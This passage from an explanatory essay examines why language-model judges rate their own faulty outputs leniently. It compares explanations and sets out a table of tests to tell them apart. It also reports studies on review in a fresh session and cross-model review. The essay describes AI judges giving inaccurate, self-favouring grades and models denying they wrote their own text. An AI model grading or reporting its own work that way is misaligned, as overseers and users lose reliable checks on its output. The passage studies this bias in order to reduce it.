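But the causation could run the other way. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that models tend to claim text they consider good, so a judge that mistakes its own faulty program for a working one may claim to have written it for that reason. Models are also often bad at recognizing their own text when asked directly. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models almost always denied having written a text, even when they had.

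Familiarity is a simpler explanation because it doesn't require the model to identify the author. A language model's own wording is more predictable to it than other text, and it may rate predictable text higher. When Pombal's team looked only at the most predictable responses, the ratio was still 1.48 on code but 0.94 on IFEval. *Self- and Other-Labels* removed differences in style by having judges rate selections instead of their own writing, and found little sign that familiarity mattered. Familiarity doesn't easily explain Khullar's results either, since the code was the same in every format.

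Those results fit better with a tendency to stay consistent. A model that has just presented a fix may continue as though the fix works. But consistency alone would lead the model to defend any fix that appears in its earlier message, and it often didn't defend other models' fixes placed there. It may also need to recognise the fix as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that it could do this by checking the text against traces of what it had intended to write. Consistency can't explain why judges in the other studies favoured their own work, because they had no earlier message to defend.

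A model may also have blind spots that affect both its writing and its grading. This is the most natural explanation for much of GPT-5's ratio of 20. Models from the same family could share these blind spots, which fits with GPT-5's ratio of about 12 for programs by other models in its family. But blind spots can't explain the drop in AUROC that Khullar's team found, because GPT-5 identified the faulty fixes almost perfectly in a fresh context.

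Different explanations therefore seem to hold for different results. To separate them for instruction following, researchers could begin with a model's own faulty replies in the conversations where it wrote them, and use constraints that code can check. They would then make one change at a time and see whether the leniency remained:

| Change | Recognition | Familiarity | Consistency | Blind spots |
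|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the reply to a fresh context | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Reword the reply but keep the violation | Disappears | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Substitute another model's reply with the same violation and equally predictable wording | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Replace the violation with a kind that the model rarely commits or overlooks | Remains | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

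Each column shows what would happen if that explanation were the only one. The researchers would have to make matching changes to compliant replies to check that a change hadn't made the judge stricter with every reply. If two explanations work together, as Khullar's results suggest, the researchers would also need to combine the changes.

### A fresh context and a different model

The travel company can reduce the problem without knowing the cause. It can copy the instructions, the conversation and the reply into a new conversation and ask for a grade there, which removes any pressure to be consistent. Using a model from another family also deals with recognition, familiarity and any blind spots that the two models don't share. A follow-up question in the original conversation is simpler and requires less new computation, because the software can reuse earlier results, but Khullar and colleagues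 advise against relying on it.

Direct tests of review in a fresh session are less encouraging than the AUROC figures. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing, and asked the model that had written the pieces to find the errors. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session scored clearly lower, at 21.7%.

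A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), added reviewers from other companies. One review by the original model in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model in fresh sessions found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original. The study offers only tentative support for mixing models. Its sole author excluded a run of doubtful origin and couldn't check the remaining same-model records against the raw output.

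Using a different model as the judge also replaces the self-report with an outside judgement, which gives up the main reason for asking the model itself. The second model is less likely to be biased about whether the first compared two routes, but it may have no evidence to judge from.
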